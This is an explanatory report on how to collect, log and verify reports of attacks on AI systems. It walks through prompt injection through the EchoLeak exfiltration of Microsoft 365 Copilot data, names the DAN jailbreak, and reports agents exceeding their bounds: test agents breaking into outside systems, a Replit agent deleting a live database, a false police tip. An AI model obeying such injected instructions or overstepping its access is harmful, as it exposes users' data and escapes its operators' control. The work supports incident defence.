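# Collecting and Verifying Public Reports of Attacks on AI Systems

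## What a report of an attack on an AI system has to show

An attack on an AI system is a deliberate attempt to steal from, alter, disable or misuse it, whether or not the attempt succeeds. Researchers have published extensively on how such attacks work, but reports of attacks on systems in everyday use are much scarcer, as Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) observe in *Beyond Predictable Paths* after consulting 23 experts from universities and industry. Many of these reports leave out what an outsider would need to check them. Companies, public agencies, journalists and volunteer databases still collect them because the people who run AI systems want to know what to defend against, and because laws such as the European Union's AI Act require some companies to report serious incidents. Anyone who collects these reports has to determine what each one claims and what evidence would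 confirm it.

### The terms

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs, such as predictions, text, recommendations or decisions, that can influence a physical or virtual environment. Spam filters and chatbots both fit this definition. An AI system includes a model, which is the mathematical object that training produces, and the software, data sources and permissions around it. Many recent reports concern large language models, which read and produce text, and agents, which are programs in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools such as a mailbox or a web browser.

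A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker could exploit, whether or not anyone has. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme gives known software vulnerabilities public identifiers, called CVEs, so that people can be sure they are discussing the same flaw. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system contributes to actual harm, with or without an attacker.

Attacks take several forms. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that a language model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them. This works because the model receives its developer's instructions, the user's question and the outside material as one run of text and cannot reliably tell which parts carry authority. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what its developer trained it to refuse. In data poisoning, the attacker tampers with a model's training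 data. An adversarial example is an input that the attacker has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the model misreads it. In model extraction, the attacker queries a model many times and uses the answers to build a copy of it.

There are public reports of most of these attacks. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024), which proposes a scheme for reporting AI security incidents, mentions cases in which attackers bypassed malware detectors, poisoned search results and reverse-engineered models. However, writers do not always distinguish between these terms. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) gives as an example of prompt injection the "DAN" prompt, a role-play prompt that users typed into ChatGPT to get around its content rules. Most people would call that a jailbreak, so a count of prompt injections depends on how the person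 counting classifies such cases.

### Events that reports mix together

News stories and databases often group attacks on AI systems with two other kinds of event. The first is an attack that uses AI, such as when a fraudster clones a voice or a hacker has a chatbot write phishing emails. In these cases the AI system does what its user wants, and the victim is someone else. The second is harm that an AI agent causes when nobody has attacked it, as when a coding agent on the programming platform Replit reportedly deleted a customer's live database in July 2025. Of nine collections that Bieringer and colleagues surveyed, five mix attacks on AI systems with offensive uses of AI, conventional security incidents and failures unrelated to security.

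An attack on an AI system, an attack carried out with AI, and an agent going wrong by itself leave different evidence, held by different parties. An attack on an AI system leaves traces in the system's inputs, where the operator (the organisation that runs the system in its own work) or the vendor (the company that develops or sells it) can look for the attacker's material. After an attack carried out with AI, the victim may have only the output, such as a fluent email, and it is hard to tell from that whether a machine wrote it. When an agent has gone wrong by itself, an investigator has to show that there is no attacker's material.

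Some events are both attacks on an AI system and attacks that use one. A criminal who jailbreaks a chatbot and then uses its advice to break into a bank has done both. The victim's view of an event can also mislead. Pustozerova and colleagues point to recent cases at OpenAI and Anthropic in which agents exceeded their intended bounds and gained unauthorised access to outside systems. To the owners of those systems this was a break-in, and their logs might look much the same if the intruder had been human.

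### The separate claims

A full report of an attack on an AI system makes five claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| An event occurred | Dated logs; the original message or file; an account from someone who saw it happen | Operator or victim; for a product that runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor |
| An AI component played a part | The model's name and version; its standing instructions; its inputs and outputs at the time | Vendor and operator |
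| An adversary caused it | The attacker's message, account or server; signs of intent; grounds for ruling out a fault or an authorised test | Vendor, operator, outside investigators |
| The adversary used the stated method | A trace of what the model read and did, step by step | Operator and vendor; a researcher can show that the method works |
| A real party suffered harm | The victim's confirmation; stolen data in outside hands; a record of losses | Victim; for the number of customers affected, the vendor |

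People often mistake evidence for one claim as evidence for another. If someone steals an employee's password and reads that employee's chatbot history, the theft is real and an AI company's name will appear in the headline, but the model was not involved. Bieringer and colleagues therefore ask reporters to say whether the attack targeted the model or the whole system around it. They also ask for the attacker's intent, which half of the experts they consulted wanted reports to include. Without some sign of intent, readers may be unable to tell whether an outsider tricked an agent into sending out a file or the agent sent it by mistake.

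Readers are most likely to take a report's claim about the attack method on trust. A researcher who rebuilds an attack and gets it to work has shown that the method is possible, but not that the intruder used it. The report usually has to rule out a more ordinary explanation too. Pustozerova and colleagues cite studies finding that attackers overwhelmingly prefer phishing, stolen credentials and compromised software suppliers to sophisticated attacks on the model itself, because the latter cost more and are less reliable. A report that names an exotic method therefore needs evidence from the event. For an agent, this means the messages it received, the tools it called, and what it read from and wrote to its memory, because an agent's failure typically unfolds over many such steps. In a simpler system, one input and one output may be enough to explain what went wrong.

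Harm is hard to establish because the person who files the report may work for the vendor and never meet the victims, or may work for one victim and know nothing of the others. When three members of Bieringer's group applied their scheme to five recorded incidents, they disagreed most over how to classify the harm, though two of them had much less background in the subject than the third. Practitioners who saw an early version complained that it called for facts that the reporter would not know or that a company would not want to share. Both complaints seem fair, and they apply to any such scheme, since no single party normally has the evidence for all five claims.

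Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) require a verbatim quotation from a source for every entry in *The Agent Incident Registry*, a catalogue of public disclosures about AI agents. They warn that the quotation establishes only that the source made the claim.

### How definitions change the record

Two careful people who have all the facts can still disagree about whether an event belongs in the record, because definitions differ. The international standard ISO/IEC 27000, whose definition Pustozerova and colleagues adopt, defines an attack as an attempt to destroy, expose, alter, disable or steal an asset, or to access or use it without authorisation, so an attack need not succeed to count. Bieringer and colleagues define an AI security incident much more narrowly. The event must affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, which roughly means that somebody sees information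 they should not, that something is no longer accurate or complete, or that authorised users cannot get access. It must also lead to harm of a listed type: injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of human rights or of legal duties that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment.

A criminal might send an email with hidden instructions to a firm whose AI assistant reads incoming mail. If a filter stops the email, it counts as an attack under ISO's definition but not as an incident under Bieringer's. If the email gets through and the assistant sends out an internal document, the system has lost confidentiality, but there is still no incident until somebody shows harm of a listed type. A leak of customers' medical details would presumably qualify, as a breach of duties under privacy law,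 while a leak of the canteen menu would not. Someone keeping a list of vulnerabilities would record the assistant's weakness in all of these cases, and would do so even if no criminal had ever emailed the firm.

The narrower definition does not mention an attacker, so an agent that corrupted its own data and caused a loss might seem to fit it. Bieringer and colleagues rule out such cases elsewhere in their scheme, where they ask for the attacker's malicious intent to make sure that an event is an AI security incident.

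A record of all attempts will be inflated by those that the best-equipped operators detect and block. A record limited to attacks that caused harm will be short, depend on victims coming forward, and omit near misses, from which people can learn a good deal, as Pustozerova and colleagues note. Recording the attempt and the harm as separate facts is sensible because it lets readers apply whichever definition they need and keeps a change of definition from looking like a change in the attacks themselves.

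### EchoLeak, claim by claim

EchoLeak is among the best documented cases of prompt injection, but published descriptions of it seem to contradict one another. The target was Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers an employee's questions from the employee's own mail, files and chats. In January 2025 researchers at Aim Security, a start-up that sold protection for AI systems, found that an outsider could email an employee hidden instructions that would make Copilot send confidential material to a server outside the company. Aim told Microsoft privately. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) gives the account of Aim's co-founder, Adir Gruss. He said that Microsoft attempted a fix in April, discovered further problems in May and took five months in all, which he thought very long for a flaw of this kind. On 11 June 2025 Aim published its findings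 and Microsoft issued an advisory under the identifier CVE-2025-32711.

Researchers certainly carried out a successful test. Aim described it and Microsoft thanked Aim for reporting the flaw, so the finder and the vendor agree, which is not the case for most reports. They also agree that the AI component mattered. GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, reproduces the official entry, which attributes the flaw to "Ai command injection". Microsoft wrote that entry itself, since it assigns the CVEs for its own products.

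The attack method is less well corroborated. The CVE entry's one-sentence description does not explain how the attack ran. The main source for that is Aim's own article, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025), which reports a working proof of concept. Reddy and Gujral, who had no part in the discovery, analyse the defences that failed, but their paper relies on Aim's account of the attack, so it does not count as a second observation. Microsoft fixed the vulnerability on its own servers, so outsiders can no longer run the original test.

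The phrase "zero-click", which nearly every account uses, also needs care. The victim had to use Copilot for the attack to work, though not to open the email or click on anything. According to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the attack begins when the victim asks Copilot about a subject that the email mentions. Kumar and colleagues also place the retrieval inside a conversation that the user starts, which fits Ravia's description of Copilot as a tool that fetches material relevant to a query. Goldman's article instead has Copilot scanning the user's mail in the background and acting on what it finds.

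No evidence has emerged of an adversary or a victim. Microsoft told Goldman that Aim's report had let it deal with the flaw "before our customers were impacted". Its disclosure said that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Ravia writes that Aim knows of no affected customers and that Microsoft has confirmed there were none. Three days after publication, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency marked exploitation as "none" in the CVE entry, which means it had no evidence of exploitation.

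These statements together are little stronger as evidence than Microsoft's alone. Aim could not see into other companies' accounts. Victims were unlikely to come forward because, as Reddy and Gujral explain, the attack would have given them no visible sign that data had left. Only Microsoft could search across its customers, and it did not explain in its statement to Goldman how it checked. The finding of no harm therefore rests on Microsoft's word, which is reasonable to believe because nothing has surfaced to contradict it.

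The labels "real-world" and "demonstrated" are both accurate for EchoLeak, because the first describes the target and the second describes the outcome. Reddy and Gujral call it the first "real-world" exploit of its kind because it worked against a commercial product that thousands of businesses used, whereas they considered earlier prompt injections largely theoretical. Their timeline records the absence of exploitation in the wild, and they credit the private disclosure with preventing harm. Kumar and colleagues, who cite that paper, list EchoLeak in their registry as demonstrated rather than as realized harm, since nobody has documented harm to a customer. Under their rule, a proof of concept remains a demonstration, even on a live system, unless it affects a real party. It is safer to sort a record of attacks by outcome, because a reader who sees "real-world exploit" will probably picture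 a victim.

The claim that EchoLeak was the first attack of its kind deserves more doubt. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Willison, 2025), a short blog post named after the article it links to, calls EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Ravia's claim holds in a narrower form, because earlier attacks either needed the user to point the chatbot at a malicious source or could extract only very restricted data. Aim also had protective software to sell, which a claim to be first would help advertise.

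Severity scores measure what an attacker could do with a flaw, but a hurried reader can mistake a high score for evidence of actual harm. Microsoft rated EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. The scores differ mainly because Microsoft judged that an attacker could reach beyond the vulnerable component. Rankiteo's *Aim Security*, a page on a site that rates companies' security risks, lists EchoLeak under the firm that discovered it, with a severity of 85 and the explanation "Attack with significant impact with customers data leaks". The source it lists is the SC Media article, in which Microsoft says that nobody had exploited the flaw.

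## Recording an attack while the evidence exists

Only records from the time could settle whether anyone exploited EchoLeak before Microsoft fixed it. The same is true of most attacks on AI systems. A model may process the attacker's text in a few seconds, and unless the operator or the vendor has arranged to keep that text, nobody can recover it later. As Pustozerova and colleagues point out, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models acknowledges that companies cannot gather the facts of an incident only in retrospect. An operator therefore has to decide what to record before it knows of any attack.

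### Why an attack can pass unnoticed

Companies usually watch for intruders in several ways. Network monitoring records which machines exchange data. Endpoint monitoring records which programs run on a computer and which files they open, and identity monitoring records who logs in and with what permissions. An ordinary intruder tends to leave a trace in at least one of these records, such as an unfamiliar program or a login from an unlikely country.

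A prompt injection may leave no obvious trace. Suppose an employee asks an AI assistant to summarise the week's mail, and one email contains a sentence telling the assistant to forward a contract to an outside address. The network monitor records a routine connection to the AI vendor, the endpoint monitor records an approved program, and the identity monitor records the employee's own account. The only thing out of order is a sentence of plain English among thousands of others, which software that searches for malicious code is not designed to catch. The consultancy RockCyber likewise explains that a firewall log does not help because the injection is in the model's input and the unauthorised tool call is in the agent's reasoning.

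Conventional logs capture some of the consequences. The mail server in this example would record that the contract went out, but it would attribute the message to the employee, and employees send contracts every day. Pustozerova and colleagues describe a related difficulty, known as the semantic gap, with agents that operate web pages. A low-level log may record a click on a certain region of the page, but the investigator needs to know that the click was on the "approve" button.

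### What NIST's workshop found

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes guidance on responding to security incidents. On 14 May 2026 it held a workshop on managing incidents that involve AI. More than 400 people from government, industry, universities and elsewhere took part, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), its 2 November bulletin announcing the workshop's report. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

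The workshop identified prompt injections, changes in a model's behaviour and unauthorised actions by agents as events that network, endpoint and identity monitoring may miss. ExecutiveGov, a trade news site, reports that participants wanted "reasoning-layer telemetry", meaning a running record of what happens between a model's input and its actions. Kyriakos Lambros of Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, proposed a related talk. In his abstract, which NIST (2026) published with the speakers' biographies, he argues that the familiar stages of incident response still apply to AI, so it doesn't need an entirely new plan. But he says existing plans don't fully cover AI, because each stage has a weak point that agents make worse. At the detection stage, he says, the weak point is that the signs of an attack move into the model's reasoning.

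Incidents are also hard to reproduce afterwards, because an AI system can respond differently under similar conditions. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so an email that misled an assistant on Monday may have no effect on Tuesday. Investigators need the original output to establish whether an attack failed, because a harmless answer when they replay the email doesn't show that it did.

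Model developers, resellers and cloud providers may control the technical records, so participants wanted contracts to include audit rights and commitments about evidence. An operator would have to negotiate these terms before an incident. NIST (2026), drawing on three workshops and a literature review, describes related problems with monitoring AI systems in everyday use. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Report Examines Barriers to Monitoring AI Systems* lists among them that companies' logs are scattered across many parts of their infrastructure and that monitoring tools have no widely accepted standards.

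The May workshop collected practitioners' opinions, which cannot establish how often conventional monitoring misses an attack. Some of these practitioners also work for companies that sell the monitoring they recommend. Their main point still holds, because it follows from where each kind of monitoring collects its data.

NIST plans to revise its incident-response guidance and may revise its guidance on logs, but MeriTalk notes that NIST has set no deadlines. NIST is considering dividing the guidance into one part on cybersecurity incidents and another on misuse and malfunction, as it had already proposed in *AI Incident Management*, the workshop's opening slides. This division may suit people who respond to incidents, but an operator deciding what to log cannot rely on it, because nobody knows in advance which kind of event will occur.

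### What to save

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, asks operators to log prompts, the model's inference activity (its processing of each request), the tools it runs and changes to its memory. RockCyber takes this list from CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework* (2026). Bieringer et al. and Pustozerova et al. ask for more detail. Together, their requests and CoSAI's are roughly as follows.

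| What to save | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Exact model version | Whether a later test used the same model, since an attack may work on one version and fail on the next |
| System prompt, meaning the developer's standing instructions | What the developer told the model to do, as opposed to what the attacker told it |
| Full inputs, including emails, files and web pages, with their origin | The attacker's own text and how it got in |
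| Outputs, including any reasoning that the model wrote out first | At which step the model's behaviour changed |
| Tool calls, with their arguments and the responses | What the agent did to other systems |
| Memory reads and writes | Whether an instruction from an earlier session took effect later |
| Permissions and identity behind each action | Whether the agent used a person's access rights or its own |
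| Timestamps | The order of events |

The full inputs are the most urgent item to record because they can disappear. Pustozerova and colleagues explain that manipulated text may exist in an agent's context (everything the model can read at a given step) only before or during the run. A summary of the inputs is not enough, because an injection can be a single sentence and whoever writes the summary will not know which sentence matters.

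Full inputs also help to show whether an agent was attacked or went wrong by itself. In October 2026 NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, voluntary guidance for organisations that train and test very capable agents. It covers incidents without an attacker, in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions. The agencies define these as actions that neither the operator nor any adversary directed. To apply that definition, an investigator needs a record of everything the agent had read.

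Tool records help distinguish between faults that can cause the same damage. A tool may malfunction, an agent may pick the wrong tool or give it the wrong arguments, or an injection may lead the agent to misuse a working tool. If an agent opened a confidential file, a record of its permissions can help show whether somebody got around the access controls or the operator gave the agent more access than it needed.

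The parts of an agent may run on several machines, and Pustozerova and colleagues warn that their clocks can disagree. If the memory server's clock is two minutes fast, the agent may appear in the combined log to read a planted instruction before the attacker wrote it. Operators need to synchronise the clocks or at least record which machine supplied each timestamp.

Some evidence is in the state of the system after the attack. The fifth of the agencies' ten practices is to collect, retain and analyse evidence. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that they ask developers to preserve model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and the environment in which the agent ran, as far as an investigation requires. Developers should also check that logging works before they restart an agent. An operator that rents a model over the internet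 does not hold the weights, so it has to record the model's version identifier instead.

### How long to keep it

The EU's AI Act requires logging throughout the lifetime of any system it classes as high-risk, and the logs must be kept for at least six months (Articles 12, 19 and 26(6)). The EU has postponed the high-risk requirements to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Pustozerova and colleagues find two weaknesses in these logging rules. The articles do not prescribe fields for tool calls, memory writes or delegation between agents. The six months may also run out before anyone recognises a compromise that an attacker has built up gradually.

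Suppose that in January an attacker emails a company's purchasing agent and gets it to save a false note about a supplier's bank details. The agent first uses the note in August and pays the wrong account. If the company deletes its logs after six months, it still has records of the note and the payment, but not the email that led to them. An investigator then cannot show whether an outsider caused the error or the agent made it on its own.

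Recent incidents in which agents acted without an attacker give some idea of how long it can take to detect, confirm or report an attack. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by an executive of the security company Mitiga, uses them to argue for keeping logs longer. A false tip that an Anthropic model sent to police in Philadelphia went undetected for 72 days, OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach there, and Google took about four months to confirm an incident of its own. All of these delays were shorter than six months, but an organisation that kept its logs for only 60 days would have had none left to examine in any of these cases.

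Nobody has established how much activity an operator needs to log from before and after an incident, and Pustozerova and colleagues list this as an open question. The right retention period probably differs by type of record. Memory writes take up much less space than full transcripts, so an operator could reasonably keep them for as long as the agent can still read the memory.

### A common form for the facts

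People outside the company can compare incidents only if reporters describe them in the same terms. In mid-2024, Bieringer and colleagues asked twelve practitioners what a reporting scheme for this purpose should contain, and built one from their answers. It has one form for vulnerabilities and another for incidents.

| Part | What the reporter fills in |
|---|---|
| V1 and I1: basic details | Identifier, reporter, organisation, date, and links between vulnerabilities and incidents |
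| V2: the system and its weakness | Model type, version and specification; intended use; origin of the data, weights and code; hardware; system prompt; attack method; whether the attack targeted only the model |
| I2: the circumstances | Physical or digital setting; stage in the system's life; actual use; who had access to what; security and fail-safe measures; evidence of the attacker's intent |
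| I3: the consequences | Laws or policies broken; harm; effect on confidentiality, integrity or availability; whether other AI systems may be at risk |
| V3 and I4: appendix | Comments and, for incidents, links to similar cases |

Vulnerabilities and incidents have separate forms because one vulnerability can lead to several incidents and one incident can involve several vulnerabilities. If three firms lose documents through the same flaw in a mail assistant, the database should hold one vulnerability record and three incident records that link to it. A researcher can then count the victims without counting the flaw three times.

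In late 2025 the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) selected the scheme as the basis for a standard on "AI common incident expressions". Bieringer and colleagues say in one place that the scheme has already been adopted, but elsewhere they discuss what could follow if it "gains acceptance as an ETSI standard", so the final standard may differ from it.

They also tested whether different people would fill in the forms the same way. Two of them first tried the scheme on 16 incidents and reworded many of its questions. Three of them later described the five recorded incidents mentioned earlier, and the group measured their agreement with the Jaccard index. This is the number of labels two people share divided by the number of different labels they use between them, and it ranges from 0 for no agreement to 1 for complete agreement. If one person labels an incident "prompt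 injection", "data leak" and "email", and another labels it "prompt injection", "data leak" and "human error", they share two labels out of four, so the index is 0.5.

Agreement on the five incidents ranged from 0.65 to 0.78, with a mean of 0.71. Two people would reach about that figure if each chose six labels and five of them matched. Bieringer and colleagues call this good agreement, which seems fair for a scheme with so many open questions. But the test covered only five incidents, and all three people had helped to write the scheme. The index also doesn't correct for labels that match by chance. Most importantly, the three worked from published descriptions, so the test measures how similarly they read the same accounts, not whether the accounts were correct or whether an operator could complete the forms from its own logs. Several of the practitioners promised to try the scheme on incidents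 inside their companies, which would be a more demanding test.

The group also asked ChatGPT to fill in the scheme for cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports. ChatGPT's agreement with the human coders was about 0.55. The group concluded that language models should only assist human coders, and that software could fill in some fields from model cards, the descriptions developers publish with their models. Newer models may do better, but a model working from a news article still cannot supply a system prompt the article leaves out.

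### What agents add to the form

Bieringer and colleagues exclude agents and systems that contain several models from their scheme, and Pustozerova and colleagues try to cover them. Many of the fields they add come in pairs, with one for what the design allowed and another for what happened. For example, an agent may have access to twenty tools but use only two during the incident, or have permission to act alone even though a person pressed "approve" at every step. Without both fields, a reader cannot tell whether the attacker exploited the agent's autonomy or a person's inattention.

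They also want a record of the whole chain of delegation. A person may give a task to one agent, which passes part of it to another, which calls an outside tool. The cause of an incident could be the original request, the data the second agent read, the tool, or a fault in the messages between the agents. Investigators need those messages, the identity each agent used, and the rules by which the agents coordinated. Sometimes every part works as its developer intended and only the combination fails, so a report on any single model would show nothing wrong.

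Pustozerova and colleagues call their list preliminary. They do not report a coder test like the earlier one, and they leave open which fields should be compulsory. The list is a good guide to what an operator might need, but nobody has yet shown that operators can collect it all at reasonable cost.

### Anthropic's review of its stored runs

In July 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, showed how much a company can find in records it has kept. Its review covered the break-ins mentioned earlier, which its own agents carried out during cybersecurity tests with no attacker involved. Mondaq, which publishes articles by law firms, carries an account of the review.

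On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. It found six in which a model had gained access to an outside organisation's systems. Four of the six involved the same organisation. Anthropic notified the organisations within days and published its findings on 30 July.

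Without stored transcripts, these events might never have been discovered, because the affected organisations had not identified them. The transcripts also helped Anthropic explain what had happened in ways the victims' logs could not, because it could report that its instructions had described the tests as simulated and offline, and that some models had reasoned about whether their targets were real. Because Anthropic knew how many runs it had searched, it could also give a rate, which is rarely possible when incidents are discovered one at a time.

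An operator could search for attacks in the same way. When researchers publish a new kind of prompt injection, a company can look for the same pattern in the past year's records, but only if it has kept its models' inputs and not just its network logs.

The review has limits as evidence. Much of the search was presumably automatic, since nobody could read 141,006 transcripts by hand in nine days, and such a search can miss what its designers did not think to look for. The review covered only cybersecurity tests. The false police tip that TechRadar mentions dates from 18 July, before Anthropic published the review, and came to light only in late September. The figures are Anthropic's own, although the company said it was discussing an outside review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

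The earliest of the six runs dated from April, so its logs had existed for months before anyone read them. Another company's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look. Mondaq's article concludes that keeping logs is necessary for control but not enough, and that somebody must also have a reason and a schedule for reading them.

### The case against recording everything

Full logs contain what people type into chatbots, including medical questions, legal problems and other people's names. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need. Logs may also contain trade secrets, such as a vendor's system prompt or a customer's contracts. MeriTalk reports that participants in NIST's workshop saw a tension between keeping prompts, outputs and tool records for investigators and protecting the sensitive information in them.

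Pustozerova and colleagues reply that a company need not disclose everything it stores. A court might see the full record, researchers who want to reproduce the attack might see part of it, and the public might see only broad categories with no narrative. A rare combination of categories can still identify the company, while very broad categories hide differences that readers need. Companies that fear exposure may report less. In response, Pustozerova and colleagues cite European aviation rules, which combine a duty to report with the removal of names and protection from punishment.

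This reply deals with disclosure, but people may also object to the storage itself. A stored prompt can leak even if the company never publishes it. Deleting logs sooner or removing personal details would reduce that risk, but either could destroy the evidence of a slow compromise. Pustozerova and colleagues say researchers have yet to examine this trade-off in depth.

A compromised agent might also alter the logs to hide what it did, and an attacker who knows the reporting scheme might design an attack that the scheme does not capture. An attacker might also cause an incident to force the victim to publish confidential details in its report. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend storage that resists tampering or at least reveals it. TechRadar's article adds that operators should keep records where the agent cannot reach them and treat the agent's own account as an unverified claim. Logs from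 the system the agent acted on are better evidence because the agent did not write them.

The contents of the logs create two further risks. Pustozerova and colleagues want operators to keep track of the authentication tokens that an agent used, since these help to trace its actions. Anyone who steals the log could use a working token like a password, so it would be safer to store an identifier for the token. The attacker's text also remains dangerous after the attack, because an AI agent used to analyse the log may read the same hidden instructions and follow them.

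The last objection is the amount of work involved. When practitioners complained that their scheme required too much, Bieringer and colleagues answered that reporters may leave fields out and can import much of the rest from a model card. Pustozerova and colleagues would let operators record a version number instead of a full copy for data that rarely changes. These concessions make the work manageable, but reporters will probably leave out the facts that are hardest to obtain, which are often the ones an outsider most needs. An operator that cannot keep everything should start with what nobody can recreate. A system prompt usually survives in the developer's files, but a web page that an agent read may have changed the next day.

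## Finding published reports and checking them against their sources

Few people who study attacks on AI systems see an operator's logs. Most work from what somebody has chosen to publish, such as a news story, a security company's blog post, a vulnerability notice or a database entry. Writers often copy from one another, so a researcher who finds an event in five places may have found only one account of it. The researcher has to trace each report back to somebody with direct knowledge of the event.

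### The main collections

Two of the best-known collections draw mainly on the news. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor uses software to pick out and group news articles. The AI Incident Database is a non-profit project whose editors review each entry. Both cover any harm in which AI played a part, so a wrongful arrest based on facial recognition can appear alongside a hijacked chatbot.

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), a non-profit project, records weaknesses in AI systems and examples of failures. Huntr, a commercial site, pays researchers for finding flaws in open-source AI software. MITRE, the US non-profit that runs the CVE list, publishes ATLAS, which catalogues the techniques attackers use against AI systems and includes case studies. MITRE also runs a service for organisations to share incidents privately.

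Bieringer and colleagues counted the entries in the public collections as of July 2026.

| Collection | Entries | Where entries come from | Main gap for someone studying attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Incidents Monitor | Over 16,600 | News, research papers | Events that no news outlet covered |
| AI Incident Database | Over 1,500 | News, research papers | The same, and most technical details |
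| AVID | Over 1,500 | Research papers, news | Many entries have no attacker or victim |
| Huntr | Over 2,300 | Researchers who submit flaws | Whether anyone has exploited the flaw |
| MITRE ATLAS case studies | 31 | Research papers, news, outside submissions | Too few cases to show how common an attack is |
| MITRE AI Incident Sharing | Open to members only | Anyone who submits an incident | Outsiders cannot read the entries |

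One collection lists flaws, another lists events and a third lists case studies, so adding their entry counts together or ranking the collections by them would be misleading.

The ATLAS figure is the easiest to misread. MITRE (2023) describes ATLAS as based on real attacks and on realistic demonstrations by red teams, groups that attack a system with permission to test it. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024) describes the case studies MITRE added that year in the same way. The 31 cases are therefore a mixture, and Bieringer and colleagues do not say how many are of each kind. MITRE also keeps adding cases, so the total soon goes out of date. Anyone who needs the number of real attacks has to read and classify each case and note the date of the version they used.

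One of the real attacks in ATLAS is called ShadowRay. Ray is software that spreads AI work across many machines, and its interface for submitting jobs did not check who was submitting them. People disputed whether this was a flaw or a feature, so security scans did not look for it. Colter and colleagues report that unknown attackers spent seven months running their own jobs on other people's machines, stealing sensitive information and using the computing power to mine cryptocurrency. Colter and colleagues put the cost to users at almost $1 billion but do not say who made the estimate. The attackers did not have to deceive a model, so the case belongs in a list of attacks on AI systems but not in one limited to attacks on models.

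### What a search turns up

In *What Is an AI Vulnerability, and Why Should We Care?*, Tuovinen and Halunen tested how useful public collections are for finding attacks. In November 2023 they searched six: the AI Incident Database, AVID, two other collections of AI cases and two general cybersecurity databases. To count, an entry had to rest on a reliable report of a real event, involve deliberate exploitation of a weakness, show real harm, and concern a weakness in the AI component itself.

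They searched two of the AI collections for words such as "attack", "breach" and "hack", and the cybersecurity databases for words such as "model" and "prompt". They then read the candidates by hand. Only six incidents met all four conditions. Another 27 met three fully and the fourth in part. Most of these were demonstrations by people with no malicious intent. Eight more might have qualified, but their entries had too little detail to tell.

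Even among these six, two are arguable, and a stricter reader might accept only four. In one, an attacker replaced a software package that PyTorch depends on with a malicious version. PyTorch is a library for building AI models, but this was an ordinary attack on a software supplier and fits the fourth condition poorly. In the other, people used prompt injection to make a Twitter bot follow their instructions, and the only harm listed is that the bot behaved in ways its owner had not intended.

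The two cybersecurity databases produced no matches. Tuovinen and Halunen suggest that attacks on AI may be rare, or that victims may keep quiet about them. They also suggest that the search may have missed reports, either because they are on websites or in company files that no database covers, or because they describe the event in words the search did not include. One of the six incidents was a fraud in which criminals got past the facial recognition of a Chinese tax system, and a report of it could easily mention invoices and a hijacked camera without using the word "adversarial". It therefore helps to search for products and consequences as well as the names of attacks.

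The entries in AVID, which looked the most promising of the six collections, were of uneven quality. One contained only placeholder text, and another described a different case, apparently because the wrong text had been pasted in. Some cases appeared twice, once as a vulnerability and once as a report. AVID has since grown from fewer than 50 entries to over 1,500, so these faults may no longer be typical, but they are still a good reason to open an entry's source before citing it.

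### What reliance on the news does to the record

Bieringer and colleagues observe that most of these databases rely on media articles rather than reports from the people involved. Journalists choose stories that will interest their readers, which affects what the databases record. Tuovinen and Halunen found many cases about self-driving cars, but attribute this to the attention such cars receive rather than to any particular weakness. A quiet attack, such as copying a contract from a company's mail assistant, gives journalists much less to write about.

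Disclosure by companies affects the record too. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, collected 253 incidents involving AI agents for a project called ROGUE-AI. Anthropic's products appear in 53 of them, OpenAI's in 50 and Microsoft's in 11. Wang and colleagues think these figures probably reflect the size and openness of each company's user base. The totals for Anthropic and OpenAI also include incidents from their own tests, so a company that discloses its failures will look worse than one that does not.

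News stories also leave out facts that most readers do not need. Wang and colleagues found that reports rarely include the model's version, its system prompt, or the conversation before the harmful action.

Relying on English sources narrows the record further. A researcher who searches in English will find an event in Brazil or Japan only if somebody has retold it in English, and the retelling may leave out a correction that appeared in the local press. None of the six vendors that Wang and colleagues name as appearing most often is Chinese, although many people use Chinese models. Chinese products may have had fewer incidents, or reports of them may not have appeared where the researchers searched. Searching in the language of the country concerned, with machine translation if necessary, is an easy way to reduce this problem.

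### Incidents that nobody has published

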